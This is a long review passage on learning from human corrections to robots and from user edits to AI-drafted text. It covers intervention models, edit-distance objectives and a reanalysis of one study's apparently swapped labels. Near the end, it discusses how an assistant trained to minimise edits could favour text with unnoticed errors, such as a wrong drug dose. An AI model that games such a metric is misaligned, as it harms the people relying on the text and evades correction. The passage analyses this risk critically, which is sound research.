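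The software uses β̂ to estimate the probability that the push was about a known feature, and changes the weights less if that probability is low. To calibrate this step, the researchers asked 12 people to correct a particular feature, and calculated β̂ with and without that feature on the robot's list. β̂ was significantly higher when the feature was on the list.

In a second experiment, also with 12 people, some corrections involved a feature that was on neither robot's list. In those cases, the cautious robot's movements were significantly closer to the goal than those of a robot with the basic rule. When the feature was on the list, the two robots did equally well. People noticed less unintended learning from the cautious robot, but they did not think it understood the task better. Their judgment seems fair, since the robot had not learned what the corrections were meant to teach.

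The method assumes that people push efficiently when they are correcting something the robot has a feature for. The robot may therefore mostly ignore a beginner's awkward pushes. An efficient push can also mislead it. For example, someone might push the arm down to keep it clear of a low shelf when the robot has no feature for shelves. If that push is also the easiest way to bring the arm closer to the table, the robot would wrongly be confident that the person wants the arm near the table.

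The better remedy is to learn the missing feature. Ngui and colleagues extend a method in which people teach a feature by moving the robot's arm from places where the feature is strong, such as above a laptop, to places where it is weak. The new version also lets people move the objects, and it can account for an object's properties. In one test, the arm had to avoid a laptop only while carrying an open cup. The older method had no information about whether the cup was open, so it learned the same rule for open and closed cups. Two of the new models made almost no error when the cup was closed.

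Ngui and colleagues also suggest that people could place the arm or an object exactly where the robot's behaviour becomes acceptable. This would show how much the preference matters relative to the effort of moving, and remove much of the doubt about why someone stopped pushing. Ngui and colleagues have not yet tested the idea.

### How much noise to expect

A robot that learns from pushes using the noisily rational formula also needs a value for β, the person's reliability. Many researchers set it to 1 or use the same value for every kind of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimated it separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, though they did not study physical pushes. They first asked for feedback on a known goal and found the β that best explained that feedback, then used that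 value to infer unknown goals.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If people always choose the best option, the true reward function is among those that fit best, whatever β the robot uses. But if someone mistakenly picks an option worth 1 less than the best, the probability of that choice under the true reward function is at most e^(−β), which is 0.37 if β is 1 and 0.007 if β is 5. A robot that assumes too high a β may therefore nearly rule out the true goal after one mistake.

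In a study with seven people, the researchers made the controls slip so that demonstrations were hard to give. Fitting β improved what the software learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The fitted values helped most when the software could also choose which kind of feedback to ask for. In simulations, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when people were unreliable, and less informative when people were reliable.

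Fitting β can also partly compensate for some systematic biases. It helped when simulated people were short-sighted, but not when they were too optimistic about what would happen. It would not compensate for people stopping short of their goal to save effort, because their corrections would stay on one side of the goal instead of scattering around it as noise would make them do.

The person in the worked model moves the robot from 0 to about 3 when the goal is 4. If their corrections vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, a calibration that ignored effort would treat the whole difference from the goal as noise and estimate a standard deviation of about 1.1. In a new task with the same distances, the software would still put the goal at 3. After 20 corrections, its standard error would be 0.25, so the true goal would be four standard errors away. Further corrections would shrink the standard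 error without moving the estimate closer to 4.

The calibration data could reveal this problem, since the goal is known and the software could check whether people stop short of it on average. Ghosal and colleagues leave the time and mental effort of giving feedback to future work.

### Corrections with a reason attached

More recent methods rely less on a weighted sum of features. Wang and Fitzgerald got accurate results from matched points only with a small neural network, since a weighted sum of the same features raised the average mismatch to 1.57. The network did about as well on corrections by people not in its training data. According to *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, the moment when someone starts to push can also help identify the goal early, but adds little to a precise estimate.

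*OopsieRecover* (2026) adds an explanation in words to the physical correction. It works with a vision-language-action model, a general program that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. When the robot makes a mistake, a person takes over, corrects it and describes the problem, for example by saying that a mug should stay upright while the robot puts it on a plate. The description identifies the property of the movement that mattered, which the correction alone doesn't show. The correction is still needed to show how that property relates to the robot's actual movements.

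A second model, which processes images and text, turns the correction and the explanation into a "gated cost". The gate specifies when the correction applies, such as while the robot is putting the mug down, and the cost measures what to reduce, such as tilt. The software uses the recorded corrections to check that, just before the person took over, the cost was high enough to trigger a response and higher than during the correction. If the proposal fails either check, the model revises it.

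The program that controls the robot stays the same. When the cost passes the trigger level in a later task, the software samples several movements from that program, predicts how each would move the relevant objects and chooses the one with the lowest cost. This removes some of the guesswork in Losey and colleagues' method, because the person says which feature matters and the feature does not have to be listed beforehand.

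In three real tasks, with three to six corrections for each, the robot completed an average of 61% of the stages, compared with 35% for the next-best method. In a simulated task with a coffee mug, it succeeded 84% of the time after eight corrections. A version of HG-DAgger, which copies what people do when they take over, succeeded 28% of the time with at least as many corrections. The robot also learned from one correction to avoid a coffee machine's steam handle. When it was then deliberately steered towards the handle in ten new scenes, it avoided a collision every time.

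The explanation could also help when a correction stops short. If someone tilts a mug most of the way back and says it should be upright, the robot can aim for upright instead of copying the angle where they stopped. The experiments did not test this directly, and people may leave things out of their explanations as well as their corrections. For example, someone might mention the laptop but not the height of the cup.

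The trigger level still depends on the person's willingness to step in. The software sets it to the lowest cost recorded just before a takeover while the gate was open, on the assumption that this level prompted the person to act. Someone who finds taking over a nuisance may wait until the mug is tilting badly. The trigger level may then be too high, and the robot will keep allowing smaller tilts that the person disliked but never thought worth correcting.

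## Experiments on when people step in and what silence means

A robot that learns from corrections also needs a way to interpret the times when nobody corrects it. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, assume that the supervisor considers some actions good enough in a given situation. The supervisor leaves the robot alone while it keeps to those actions, even if they would have acted differently. As soon as the robot does anything else, the supervisor takes over and brings it back.

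Their software learns a cost for each action in each situation. The cost should be below some threshold when the supervisor did nothing, and above that threshold just before a takeover. During the takeover, the supervisor's action should have a lower cost than the alternatives. This is a basic form of the effort-limited reading, but it doesn't explain where the threshold comes from.

Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a model car, with a human driver who tried to step in as consistently as possible. The car needed 311 samples of human driving to take a right turn without collisions. With HG-DAgger, which copies takeovers and ignores silence, it needed only 223, but it weaved, and its steering was about 60% jerkier. People take over when something is going wrong, so takeovers contain a lot of sudden steering. Spencer and colleagues' method also learned from the stretches where the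 driver did nothing, which gave it examples of acceptable smooth driving.

In simulation, they also varied how bad the car's driving had to be before the expert took over. The car learned best when this threshold was moderate. An expert who stepped in at the slightest fault kept the car from making mistakes it could learn from, and one who hardly ever stepped in taught it almost nothing.

These results show that silence can be useful when the supervisor is alert and consistent. Spencer and colleagues note that supervising requires alertness and leave less consistent or less skilled experts to future work.

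### Putting a cost on stepping in

In Spencer and colleagues' model, a supervisor always steps in once the robot crosses the threshold. Korkmaz and Bıyık make stepping in a matter of probability:

P(step in) = Φ(value of own action − expected value of robot's action − c)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into a probability of 50% and 1 into 84%. As before, c is the cost of stepping in.

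When c is 1, a person steps in 84% of the time if their own action is worth 2 more than the one they expect from the robot, and 16% of the time if the two actions are worth the same. Silence is therefore about five times as likely when the robot is doing as well as the person would than when it is doing worse by 2. When c is 3, the person stays silent 84% of the time in the first case and 99.9% in the second, so silence is very weak evidence of how well the robot is doing.

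The model also assumes that when people intervene, they choose their own action by the noisily rational formula. It multiplies the probability of that action by the overall probability of stepping in. This is slightly inconsistent, because the first formula makes people more likely to step in when they have a better action in mind.

The robot doesn't need to know the values in advance. Under noisily rational choice with β set to 1, the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between their log probabilities. Korkmaz and Bıyık can therefore train two neural networks, one to predict what the person would do and one to predict what the person expects the robot to do. Silent moments help train both, since a large gap between the two would have made silence unlikely.

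Ten people used the system while a robot arm tried to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole. They could take over whenever they liked, and did so about 30–40% of the time. The model was better at predicting when they would step in than both a rule that always predicted silence and a neural network trained on earlier rounds.

This is evidence that the model captures some of what prompts people to act, but it doesn't show that c measures effort. The researchers set c to 3 in one simulated task, 150 in another and 70 on the real robot, because the logarithms vary in scale between tasks. They also didn't test whether people step in less when doing so is harder. The model assumes that people know what the robot is likely to do. It also accounts for only the present moment, so it can't represent someone who waits to see whether the robot recovers.

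### How often silence was wrong

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* reports an experiment that lets us check how often silence was misleading. Sixty people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into holes of the same colour. The researchers decided in advance how each attempt would end if nobody helped. The robot would succeed in 25% of attempts for half of the people and 75% for the other half. In half of the planned failures, it would head for a hole of the wrong colour, and in the rest it would miss the holes but land near the right one.

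The researchers told people that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more if it succeeded, which gave them good reason to step in. In fact, the robot learned nothing and everyone received the full payment.

People reportedly failed to correct 11.3% of the worse robot's failures and 2.8% of the better robot's. They unnecessarily corrected 2.0% of the worse robot's successes and 9.8% of the better robot's. The researchers suggest that people give a poor robot the benefit of the doubt and hold a good one to a higher standard.

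But these figures conflict with another pair of results. The researchers also report what share of the uncorrected attempts were failures: 4.1% for the worse robot and 7.1% for the better one. The worse robot had 48 planned failures per person, and 11.3% of 48 is 5.4. It had 16 planned successes, of which people left 15.7 alone. The share should therefore be about

5.4 / (5.4 + 15.7) = 25.7%

Averaging each person's share can't explain the difference. Nobody could leave more than 64 attempts alone, so the average share must be at least 5.4 / 64, or 8.5%.

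The figures fit much better if we exchange the labels of the two robots.

| Labels | Robot's planned success rate | Failures left alone | Successes corrected | Share of silent attempts that were failures, calculated | Same share, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 25% | 11.3% | 2.0% | 25.7% | 4.1% |
| As printed | 75% | 2.8% | 9.8% | 1.0% | 7.1% |
| Exchanged | 25% | 2.8% | 9.8% | 8.5% | 7.1% |
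| Exchanged | 75% | 11.3% | 2.0% | 3.7% | 4.1% |

The appendix gives separate figures for the last 32 attempts. If the planned failures were evenly spread, swapping the labels gives shares of 2.6% for the worse robot and 2.7% for the better one, close to the reported 2.5% and 3.1%. With the labels as printed, the worse robot's share would be 20%, but the reported figure is 3.1%.

The correction counts are less conclusive. People corrected the worse robot 1,411 times and the better one 539 times. The printed rates imply 1,287 and 608, while the swapped rates imply 1,447 and 455. Neither pair matches the actual counts, though the swapped rates are closer overall. Swapped labels are the most likely explanation, but checking this would require the original data.

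If the labels were swapped, one of the study's main findings is reversed, and people actually missed more failures when supervising the better robot and made more unnecessary corrections when supervising the worse one. The researchers had predicted this because they expected people to trust the better robot more, but they then rejected the prediction. Their later paper, *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, repeats the original finding that people sometimes correct a competent robot unnecessarily.

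With the labels exchanged, silence was good evidence of success but not proof. If the person did nothing, the chance that an attempt had failed fell from 25% to 4.1% for the better robot and from 75% to 7.1% for the worse one.

People left failures alone about four times as often with the better robot. By the Bayesian reasoning in the worked model, an observer who sees no correction should lower the estimated odds of failure by a factor of about 9 for the better robot and 32 for the worse one. An observer who measures how reliable silence is while a robot is still poor may therefore trust silence too much once the robot improves.

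People also missed more failures in the first half of the session than in the second. If they had been growing tired of making corrections, they would have missed more in the second half, so the early misses probably had more to do with learning to recognize failures.

### People stepped in sooner on the better robot

When the robot took efficient paths, people stepped in after an average of 13.5 seconds with the better robot and 14.3 seconds with the worse one. When its movements were designed to reveal its destination early, the averages were 13.6 and 14.8 seconds. These differences are small, but they came near the end of the movement. When people stepped in, the better robot had 14–16% of its path left, compared with 4–5% for the worse robot. This pattern did not appear when the robot's movements disguised its destination.

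The labels could be wrong here too, and the planned outcomes provide no way to check. But the timing analysis used individual corrections, as did another analysis that found far more corrections for the worse robot than for the better one, as expected. The error rates came from a separate calculation for each person. The timing labels are therefore somewhat more likely to be right.

If they are, a simple cost model has trouble explaining the result, because in Korkmaz and Bıyık's formula, people who expect more from the robot have less reason to step in. The researchers' explanation, that people have high expectations, fits the timing better, because a small deviation by a reliable robot may surprise them. People may also watch a reliable robot less closely, and so miss more failures, yet react quickly to the ones they notice.

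Effort could also have played a part, because someone who has to correct three attempts in four may learn to let the robot carry the shape most of the way and then make a short correction at the end. The experiment can't distinguish this from patience with a poor robot. The researchers treated all 1,950 corrections as independent, although each person made many of them, so their statistics overstate how certain the differences are.

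Movements that revealed the destination early did not significantly improve people's accuracy. The experiment had only ten people for each combination of robot and type of movement, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

### What the timing of a correction adds

The same team studied timing in more detail in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, using 3,585 corrections by 120 people. They say the data came from the earlier study, but that study described only 60 people, so the two datasets probably overlap.

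First, two models were used to predict whether and when people would step in. One used seven features of the robot's movement, including whether the robot was heading straight for the goal and how clearly its movement revealed its destination. The other used only optimality, meaning how much the movement so far had lengthened the route to the goal. The seven-feature model was better at predicting which attempts people would correct, and usually better at predicting when. Both models missed many of the corrections that came latest in an attempt.

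Removing optimality from the seven features generally made the predictions worse, so people seem to respond to it. Removing the distance to the goal made the predictions better, which the researchers take to mean that people pay more attention to how the robot is moving than to how far it has left to go. These results are evidence against the idea that people care only about path length, but they do not rule out noisily rational choice, since people may be choosing by a reward function with several features.

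The researchers then tested whether the timing of a correction helps identify the person's goal. When someone took hold of the robot, a model could use the gripper's position, the initial direction of the push and the time. Adding the time made the inferred goal more accurate for corrections in the first 90% of the robot's path, but less accurate when the researchers included later corrections. Late in the path, the gripper was usually so close to the goal that its position was enough.

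Once the person had let go, timing no longer helped, because people usually released the gripper very close to the goal. This task therefore shows little sign of the partial corrections that Acerbi and colleagues found in the laboratory. A shape either drops into its hole or doesn't, so someone who stops slightly short gains nothing from the correction. In tasks like this, an observer can treat the final position as almost exactly what the person wanted, but can't conclude from it that the person approved of the route or the speed.

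### What happened before the correction

In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald studied the movement that led up to each correction. They used the 876 corrections from the same dataset that came in the first 90% of the planned path. In one model, the robot's behaviour got steadily worse, from the person's point of view, until they stepped in. In another, it improved up to some point and then got worse.

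The model that assumed a steady decline worked better than the one with a peak. The average mismatch between the inferred goal and the true one was 0.16, compared with 0.24. Comparing the original and corrected motions at matched points lowered the mismatch to 0.07. But the steady-decline model was the best at predicting how soon a correction would come, with an average error of 0.94 seconds in the best setting, compared with 1.18 seconds for the matched-point comparison.

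A model that combined both kinds of evidence did well on both tasks, though it was not significantly better than the best single model on either. Shuffling the order of the robot's recent behaviour made five of the six models' forecasts less accurate. People therefore seem to respond to how the robot's behaviour changes over time as well as to what it is doing at the moment.

An adapted version of Korkmaz and Bıyık's model was less accurate on both tasks. Wang and Fitzgerald replaced the original's two models of action with two models of value, so this is not a direct test of the original. They also included only attempts that ended in a correction. Their forecasts therefore assume that a person will step in and predict only when, so they can't show what it means when someone never does.

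### Stepping in when progress stalls

The idea that people respond to a trend also appears in *Q-OIL*, which analyses eight people supervising a simulated robot as it learned three tasks. To compare two explanations for why people took over, the researchers trained separate software to do each task well and used it to estimate how promising each situation and action was.

Luo and colleagues offered one explanation of when people step in. Their simulated expert may take over whenever the robot's action is worse than the expert's own by more than a set margin, though they warned that real people might behave differently. In the new data, the robot's actions were about as good just before takeovers as at other times, but its recent progress had usually stalled or reversed.

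The researchers built a model that makes a takeover more likely when the robot has made too little progress over a recent stretch of time. On data they had set aside, it identified 61% of the moments when people were in control, and 17.5% of the moments it flagged were correct. A model based on bad actions identified 45%, with 11.4% of its flags correct. Random flags would have been correct 8.4% of the time. Progress therefore predicted takeovers better than the quality of single actions did, but most of the progress model's flags were still wrong.

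The result may also depend partly on the instructions. The researchers say that participants stepped in when they thought the robot was failing or making too little progress. If participants had been asked to do this, the data would reflect how well they followed instructions more than what they would do on their own. Still, others had noticed something similar. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) is based on the intuition that people take over when a robot struggles to get into a difficult part of a task and hand back control once it is through.

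If people do wait for progress to stall before stepping in, their silence is weak evidence that they approve of how the robot does the task. A supervisor may never take over from a robot that carries a cup steadily towards its destination but holds it too high. An observer could infer from the supervisor's silence that the robot was making progress, but not that the supervisor approved of each action along the way.

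### Takeovers as examples to copy

People who step in at the right moment may still choose poor actions. *Q-OIL* scores each human action by dividing the number of steps it leaves to the goal by the number the best action in the same situation would leave. A perfect action scores 1. Ordinary demonstrations averaged 1.91 and takeovers averaged 3.16. If the best action left 20 steps, these averages would correspond to about 38 and 63 steps.

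One action should rarely add 43 steps, so the scores may exaggerate how badly people did. The reference software may undervalue movements unlike its own, and small delays near the goal produce large ratios. Takeovers also tend to happen in awkward situations, while demonstrations include easy stretches. But people also did poorly on another measure. In 83% of takeovers, they made slower progress than the reference software would have, and in 30% they moved further from success.

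The participants had all operated robots remotely before, so lack of practice is not the whole explanation. They had to steer the arm with a special mouse while watching two camera views, often after something had already gone wrong. They may also have used a different strategy from the robot's, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot was learning to grasp it from the right. Both the people and the trained robots succeeded about 70–80% of the time, which suggests that many of the differences came from choice of strategy. A robot that copies both strategies can end up switching between them.

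*Q-OIL* therefore uses takeovers as hints about what to try. The software gives the robot a small bonus for actions taken during a takeover, and this bonus matters less as takeovers become rarer. It keeps a separate estimate of value without the bonus, so that the bonus doesn't spread back to the actions that led to the takeover. Otherwise, the robot could learn to repeat mistakes because a person's help had followed them.

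In one test, a two-armed robot had to put a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack. It succeeded in 50% of attempts with this method and in none with a method that combined copying with reinforcement learning. In another, it poured coffee beans into a beaker in 70% of attempts, compared with 30% for the other method, though each method had only ten attempts. People also controlled the robot for less of the training time, 18% instead of 25% in the first task and 11% instead of 24% in the second. These results support treating corrections as imperfect evidence, but they don't show why the corrections were imperfect.

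### Effort or inattention

None of these experiments changed how hard it was to step in while keeping the task the same, so the evidence that effort matters is indirect. The 2025 study with the coloured shapes made the most direct attempt to measure effort, comparing the physical effort of each correction with how precisely the person placed the shape. The researchers found a positive correlation in all six groups and interpreted this as evidence of a trade-off between effort and precision.

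But the six correlations were weak, ranging from 0.01 to 0.18, and only two could be confidently distinguished from zero. The largest accounts for about 3% of the variation in rank.

A stronger correlation would not have settled the question either. In the worked model, a person who starts further from the goal pushes further but also leaves a larger error, so across one person's corrections from different starting points, more effort would go with less precision. If people started from the same point but some cared more about the result, those people would push further and leave a smaller error, and the correlation would be positive. A useful test would have to compare corrections that began with the same error.

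The timing of corrections is compatible with people trying to save effort. About three-quarters of the 3,585 corrections came in the last tenth of the robot's planned path. Waiting left most of the movement to the robot and would sometimes have made a correction unnecessary. But people may have waited only because they couldn't yet tell where the robot was going. Near misses in particular would have been hard to recognise until the end.

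The other findings fit different explanations better. People corrected the better robot earlier, which suggests that their expectations matter, and their takeovers were poor, which suggests that skill and strategy matter too. If the labels are indeed exchanged, people also missed failures with the better robot, which looks more like inattention. Stepping in took the same effort with either robot, but people had less reason to watch the reliable one closely.

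An observer who explains all silence by a single parameter c, the effort of making a correction, will confuse people who are saving effort with people who aren't watching. People who stay silent to save effort should still correct serious faults, so their silence is good evidence that there were none. If they weren't watching, they could have missed a serious fault as easily as a small one.

The experiment with coloured shapes could help to show whether people stay silent to save effort or because they aren't watching closely. Missing the holes lost a person as much money as using the wrong hole, but usually took a shorter push to correct. Someone saving effort should therefore have corrected near misses at least as often as wrong holes, while someone who wasn't watching closely should have overlooked more near misses, because they were harder to see. The researchers report only one combined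 rate for both kinds of failure.

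## Studies of edits to text and code

People who edit a draft email usually fix what bothers them and send it, without making it as good as they could. Writing and coding tools can record each draft and the user's edited version, so edits are easier to collect than pushes on a robot arm. With both, the question is what the person would have changed if making changes took no effort.

### Better, but not the best

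*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) studies systems whose users improve a result without perfecting it. For example, if a search engine lists pages A, B, C and D, and the user clicks on B and D, the user would probably have preferred the order B, D, A, C, though another list might have been better still.

In coactive learning, the system proposes something in each round and the user returns an improved version. After each round, the system updates its feature weights by the same rule that Losey and colleagues' robots used after a push. The theory describes the quality of the user's feedback with a number α between 0 and 1:

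U(returned) − U(proposed) ≥ α × (U(best) − U(proposed)) − ξ

U is the value to the user. If α is 0.5, the user achieves at least half of the improvement that was possible. The slack ξ is zero in rounds where they manage this, and otherwise measures how far they fell short. After T rounds, the average gap in value between the best option and the proposed one is at most

(average ξ) / α + 2R‖w\*‖ / (α√T)

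where R limits the size of the features and ‖w\*‖ is the size of the user's true weights.

In the proof, the system proposes whatever scores highest on its current weights, so the user's version can't score higher on them. This keeps the weights from growing faster than 2R√T. But each improvement by the user moves the weights in the direction of the true ones, by exactly the value gained. The total value gained therefore can't exceed 2R√T × ‖w\*‖, and since each gain is at least a fraction α of the gap, the average gap must shrink. Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general.

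The system doesn't need to know α, but it learns more slowly from impatient users. If their edits achieve a tenth of the possible improvement instead of half, the guarantee is five times weaker, and the system needs 25 times as many rounds to compensate.

In the worked model, stopping a correction short does less harm than the fixed effort of stepping in. The person who wanted the robot at 4 but moved it only from 0 to 3 reduced the loss from 24 to 1.5. This is 94% of the possible improvement, because the last stretch matters least. But the effort of stepping in leads the same person to ignore errors of up to 1.33 units, which carry a loss of up to 2.67. When they change nothing, the system's weights don't change either, and ξ/α equals the whole remaining gap. The guarantee then allows the system to go on making errors of that size forever.

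Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether ordinary behaviour provides usable feedback by reanalysing the searches of 16 students who had each answered ten questions using Google. They moved every result a student had clicked to the top of the list, then used relevance rankings by five assessors to compare the new list with the original. The new list was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. For most of the rest, the student had clicked only the top result or nothing, so the list stayed the same. Some students had unknowingly received Google's top ten results in reverse order, and their clicks were still informative.

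### Counting edits as effort

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, applied a similar idea to language models. They measured the user's effort by edit distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the edited version. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models process. The goal was to minimize the total edit distance over 200 documents.

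The CIPHER method leaves the language model unchanged. After a substantial edit, it prompts the model to describe a preference that would explain the edit, such as "bullet points, brief". For a new document, it finds the most similar earlier ones, combines the preferences stored with them, and adds the result to the model's instructions. Users can read and correct these descriptions.

In tests of CIPHER, GPT-4 played the user, with a hidden preference for each type of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and emojis for summaries of scientific papers. The best versions of CIPHER reduced total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with a system that learned nothing. Inferring one preference for all types of document made the summaries worse than learning nothing. In a small check, three people edited summaries to match preferences the researchers gave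 them, and made about twice as many changes to CIPHER's summaries as to those of a system given the true preference.

When an edit is small or absent, CIPHER stores the preference it just used, as though the user had confirmed it. This worked for the simulated user, who left a draft alone only if it satisfied the preference. A busy person might leave a draft alone because it was tolerable, and CIPHER would then reuse a slightly wrong preference for similar documents.

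Edit distance is also a crude measure of effort. Moving a 40-word paragraph can count as 80 changes (40 deletions and 40 insertions) but takes a few seconds with cut and paste. Changing a dose from 5 to 50 milligrams may count as one change, though the doctor might have had to open the patient's record to find the right figure. According to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, doctors make both kinds of change, correcting details such as doses and turning long paragraphs into lists.

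Reading a draft takes effort even if the reader changes nothing. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes from recorded conversations, cites a simulation in which clinicians took 4.5 minutes on average to edit each note. Edit distance can't show how much of that time they spent checking. Keystroke records, such as those analysed in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), at least show when people paused and which changes they reversed.

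### One edit, three kinds of evidence

Misra and colleagues consider three ways for a model to learn from an edit. It can use the edit as a target to copy, use it as a preference pair, or treat the edit distance as a penalty and learn to reduce it by trial and error.

The three methods treat an unedited draft differently. Copying uses it as a perfect example. Measuring edits as a cost gives it zero, the best possible score. Preference training gets no information from it, because the better and worse texts are identical, so it is the only method of the three that doesn't count a lack of edits as approval.

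To compare the methods, Misra and colleagues define an ideal model, π\*, which favours texts that users edit little but stays fairly close to the original model, π₀:

π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(−c(y) / τ)

Here c(y) is the expected edit distance when the user receives text y, and τ sets how closely the ideal model follows the original. They then make two assumptions about users. The first is the balance equation:

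P(edit y into y′) / P(edit y′ into y) = π\*(y′) / π\*(y)

The first assumption is that users turn worse texts into better ones more often than the reverse, in exact proportion to how much the ideal model favours the better text. The second is that users have at least some probability γ of writing the best text, whatever the draft.

Under these assumptions, one round of editing reduces the distance between the distribution of texts and the ideal to at most 1 − γ times its original value. Suppose the distance is 0.8 on a scale where 1 means no overlap. If γ is 0.3, the edited texts are still up to 0.56 away. A model that copies them will have the same error, and collecting more edits of the same kind won't remove it. Having users edit each new model's drafts reduces the error further. After five rounds, the distance would be at most 0.13, ignoring errors from limited data. If γ is only 0.05,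 it could still be 0.62.

Preference training has no such floor. With enough data, it can get arbitrarily close to the ideal, provided that the balance equation holds and the recorded drafts and edits are varied enough to distinguish good models from bad ones. Learning from cost works without the balance equation, but it requires drafts that cover the kinds of text the ideal model would write and a cost simple enough to learn from examples.

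Because each method can fail where another succeeds, Misra and colleagues also combined them. Their early ensemble trains one model both to copy edits and to satisfy preferences. Their late ensemble trains several models separately and chooses among them during use. It mostly picks the model with the lowest average edit distance so far, but gives extra chances to models it has rarely tried.

They tested these methods on tasks adapted from Gao and colleagues, again with a language model as the user. One simulated user edited drafts to satisfy every item in a hidden list of preferences, while another satisfied only a random selection of the items in each draft. The training data contained 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails from one of these users, and the final test always used the first user. The table shows the average edit distance in that test, divided by the length of the draft.

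| Method | Summaries, trained on thorough edits | Summaries, trained on partial edits | Emails, trained on thorough edits | Emails, trained on partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Copying edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Early ensemble | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Late ensemble | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

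For summaries, copying worked well only when the edits were thorough, as the theory predicts, and hardly helped when they were partial. Preference pairs did somewhat better with partial edits but made the summaries worse with thorough ones. One reason may be that models trained on preferences tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, although the researchers trimmed long repetitions. For emails, preference pairs beat copying with both kinds of edit.

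The late ensemble was never more than 0.08 behind the best method in these averages, while the early ensemble was 0.15 behind in one case. The two were almost level on the researchers' own measure of the worst gap, at 0.159 and 0.161, presumably because the researchers found the worst case in each run before averaging. The results were similar when a different language model played the user in the test. The researchers did not test learning from cost, because it was hard to implement.

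The simulated user who made partial edits chose at random which preferences to apply, so every preference affected some of the edits, and the full list could be inferred from the whole dataset. A real person with limited patience is more likely to fix the same important faults each time and always leave the same minor ones. If someone never changes a stiff closing line, neither copying nor preference pairs can show that they dislike it, however many emails they edit.

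### What the theory assumes about users

The balance equation seems to allow for effort. Suppose a user chooses between keeping a text and rewriting it by the noisily rational formula, and subtracts the effort of editing from the value of the result. If editing y into y′ takes as much effort as the reverse, effort cancels from the main part of the ratio:

P(y into y′) / P(y′ into y) = exp(U(y′) − U(y)) × N(y′) / N(y)

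But N(y), the normaliser for everything the user could do with y, also depends on effort, and it generally differs between texts.

In an example where β is 1, a user values a better version of a draft 1 more than the draft itself. If editing took no effort, the user would change the draft into the better version with probability 0.73 and the better version into the draft with probability 0.27, a ratio of 2.7. If editing took 3 units of effort in either direction, these probabilities would be 0.119 and 0.018, a ratio of 6.6. An observer who estimated the difference in value from the natural logarithm of the ratio alone would then get 1.9, although the actual difference is still 1.

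Some value of τ can still satisfy the balance equation when there are only two texts, but with many texts the same τ must fit every pair, and in general no value does.

Effort affects the second assumption more directly. In this example, it lowers the chance that the user writes the best text from 0.73 to 0.12. If the rewrite took 10 units of effort, the chance would be about one in 8,000. The assumption has to hold for every possible draft, so γ can be no larger than the chance of a perfect rewrite from the worst draft. For long documents, γ may be so close to zero that the theory gives almost no guarantee for copying.

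Misra and colleagues give one example of a user who satisfies both assumptions. Whatever the draft, this user writes the best text with some probability and otherwise picks any text at random. If that probability is 0.3 and there are 100 possible texts, the user leaves a draft that isn't the best text unchanged only 0.7% of the time. The example shows that the assumptions are consistent with each other, but it describes someone who ignores the draft and doesn't mind rewriting it.

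### The objection to minimising edits

An assistant can reduce edits by writing better or by writing text whose faults people don't notice or don't think worth fixing, and edit distance can't distinguish between the two.

Suppose an assistant can draft either of two versions of a medical note. The first gives the right dose in a format the doctor dislikes, so the doctor always changes two words. The second gives the wrong dose in the doctor's preferred format, and the doctor notices the error one time in five and changes one word. The expected edit distance is 2 words for the first note and 0.2 for the second, so training to minimise edits would favour the note with the wrong dose.

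The objection applies to evaluation as well as training. Every number in Misra and colleagues' table is an edit distance, and their late ensemble uses edit distance to choose between models. This was reasonable with a simulated user who checked each draft against a list. With people, a lower score could also mean they had stopped reading carefully.

Copying and preference training are less likely to teach a model to escape correction, because they don't reward it for finding new ways to do so. But copying teaches a model to repeat any error that users overlook, and preference pairs don't remove that error.

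### What real writers leave in place

The strongest evidence for the objection comes from Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs about three political proposals. One of three AI models then produced another paragraph on each proposal from the person's rating, notes or full text. The researchers asked participants to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but participants edited it only 23% of the time, and most of their changes were small.

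A separate group of readers, who didn't know how the paragraphs had been produced, rated the AI-assisted writers about 4 points more extreme in their views and about 8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. The writers didn't want to seem more extreme. When asked how acceptable it would be for AI to have this effect, they gave an average rating of 35 out of 100. Yet they preferred the AI's paragraph to their own 63% of the time.

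People may have failed to notice the exaggeration, or accepted it in return for clearer writing. In a second study, warning people that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme had no reliable effect on how often they edited. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance probably doesn't explain people's preference. But a general warning doesn't show someone which sentence has changed their meaning, so people may still have missed the exaggeration in their own paragraph.

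In a third study, the software generated several paragraphs and chose the one it predicted would distort the writer's position least. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, but people also preferred the AI's version less often, in 49% of cases instead of 59%. People liked sounding clear and confident, and readers tended to see confident writers as more extreme. A developer who trained a model only to win acceptance would have a reason to leave the exaggeration in. But the participants had little at stake, and might have edited more carefully if they had been writing to an employer.

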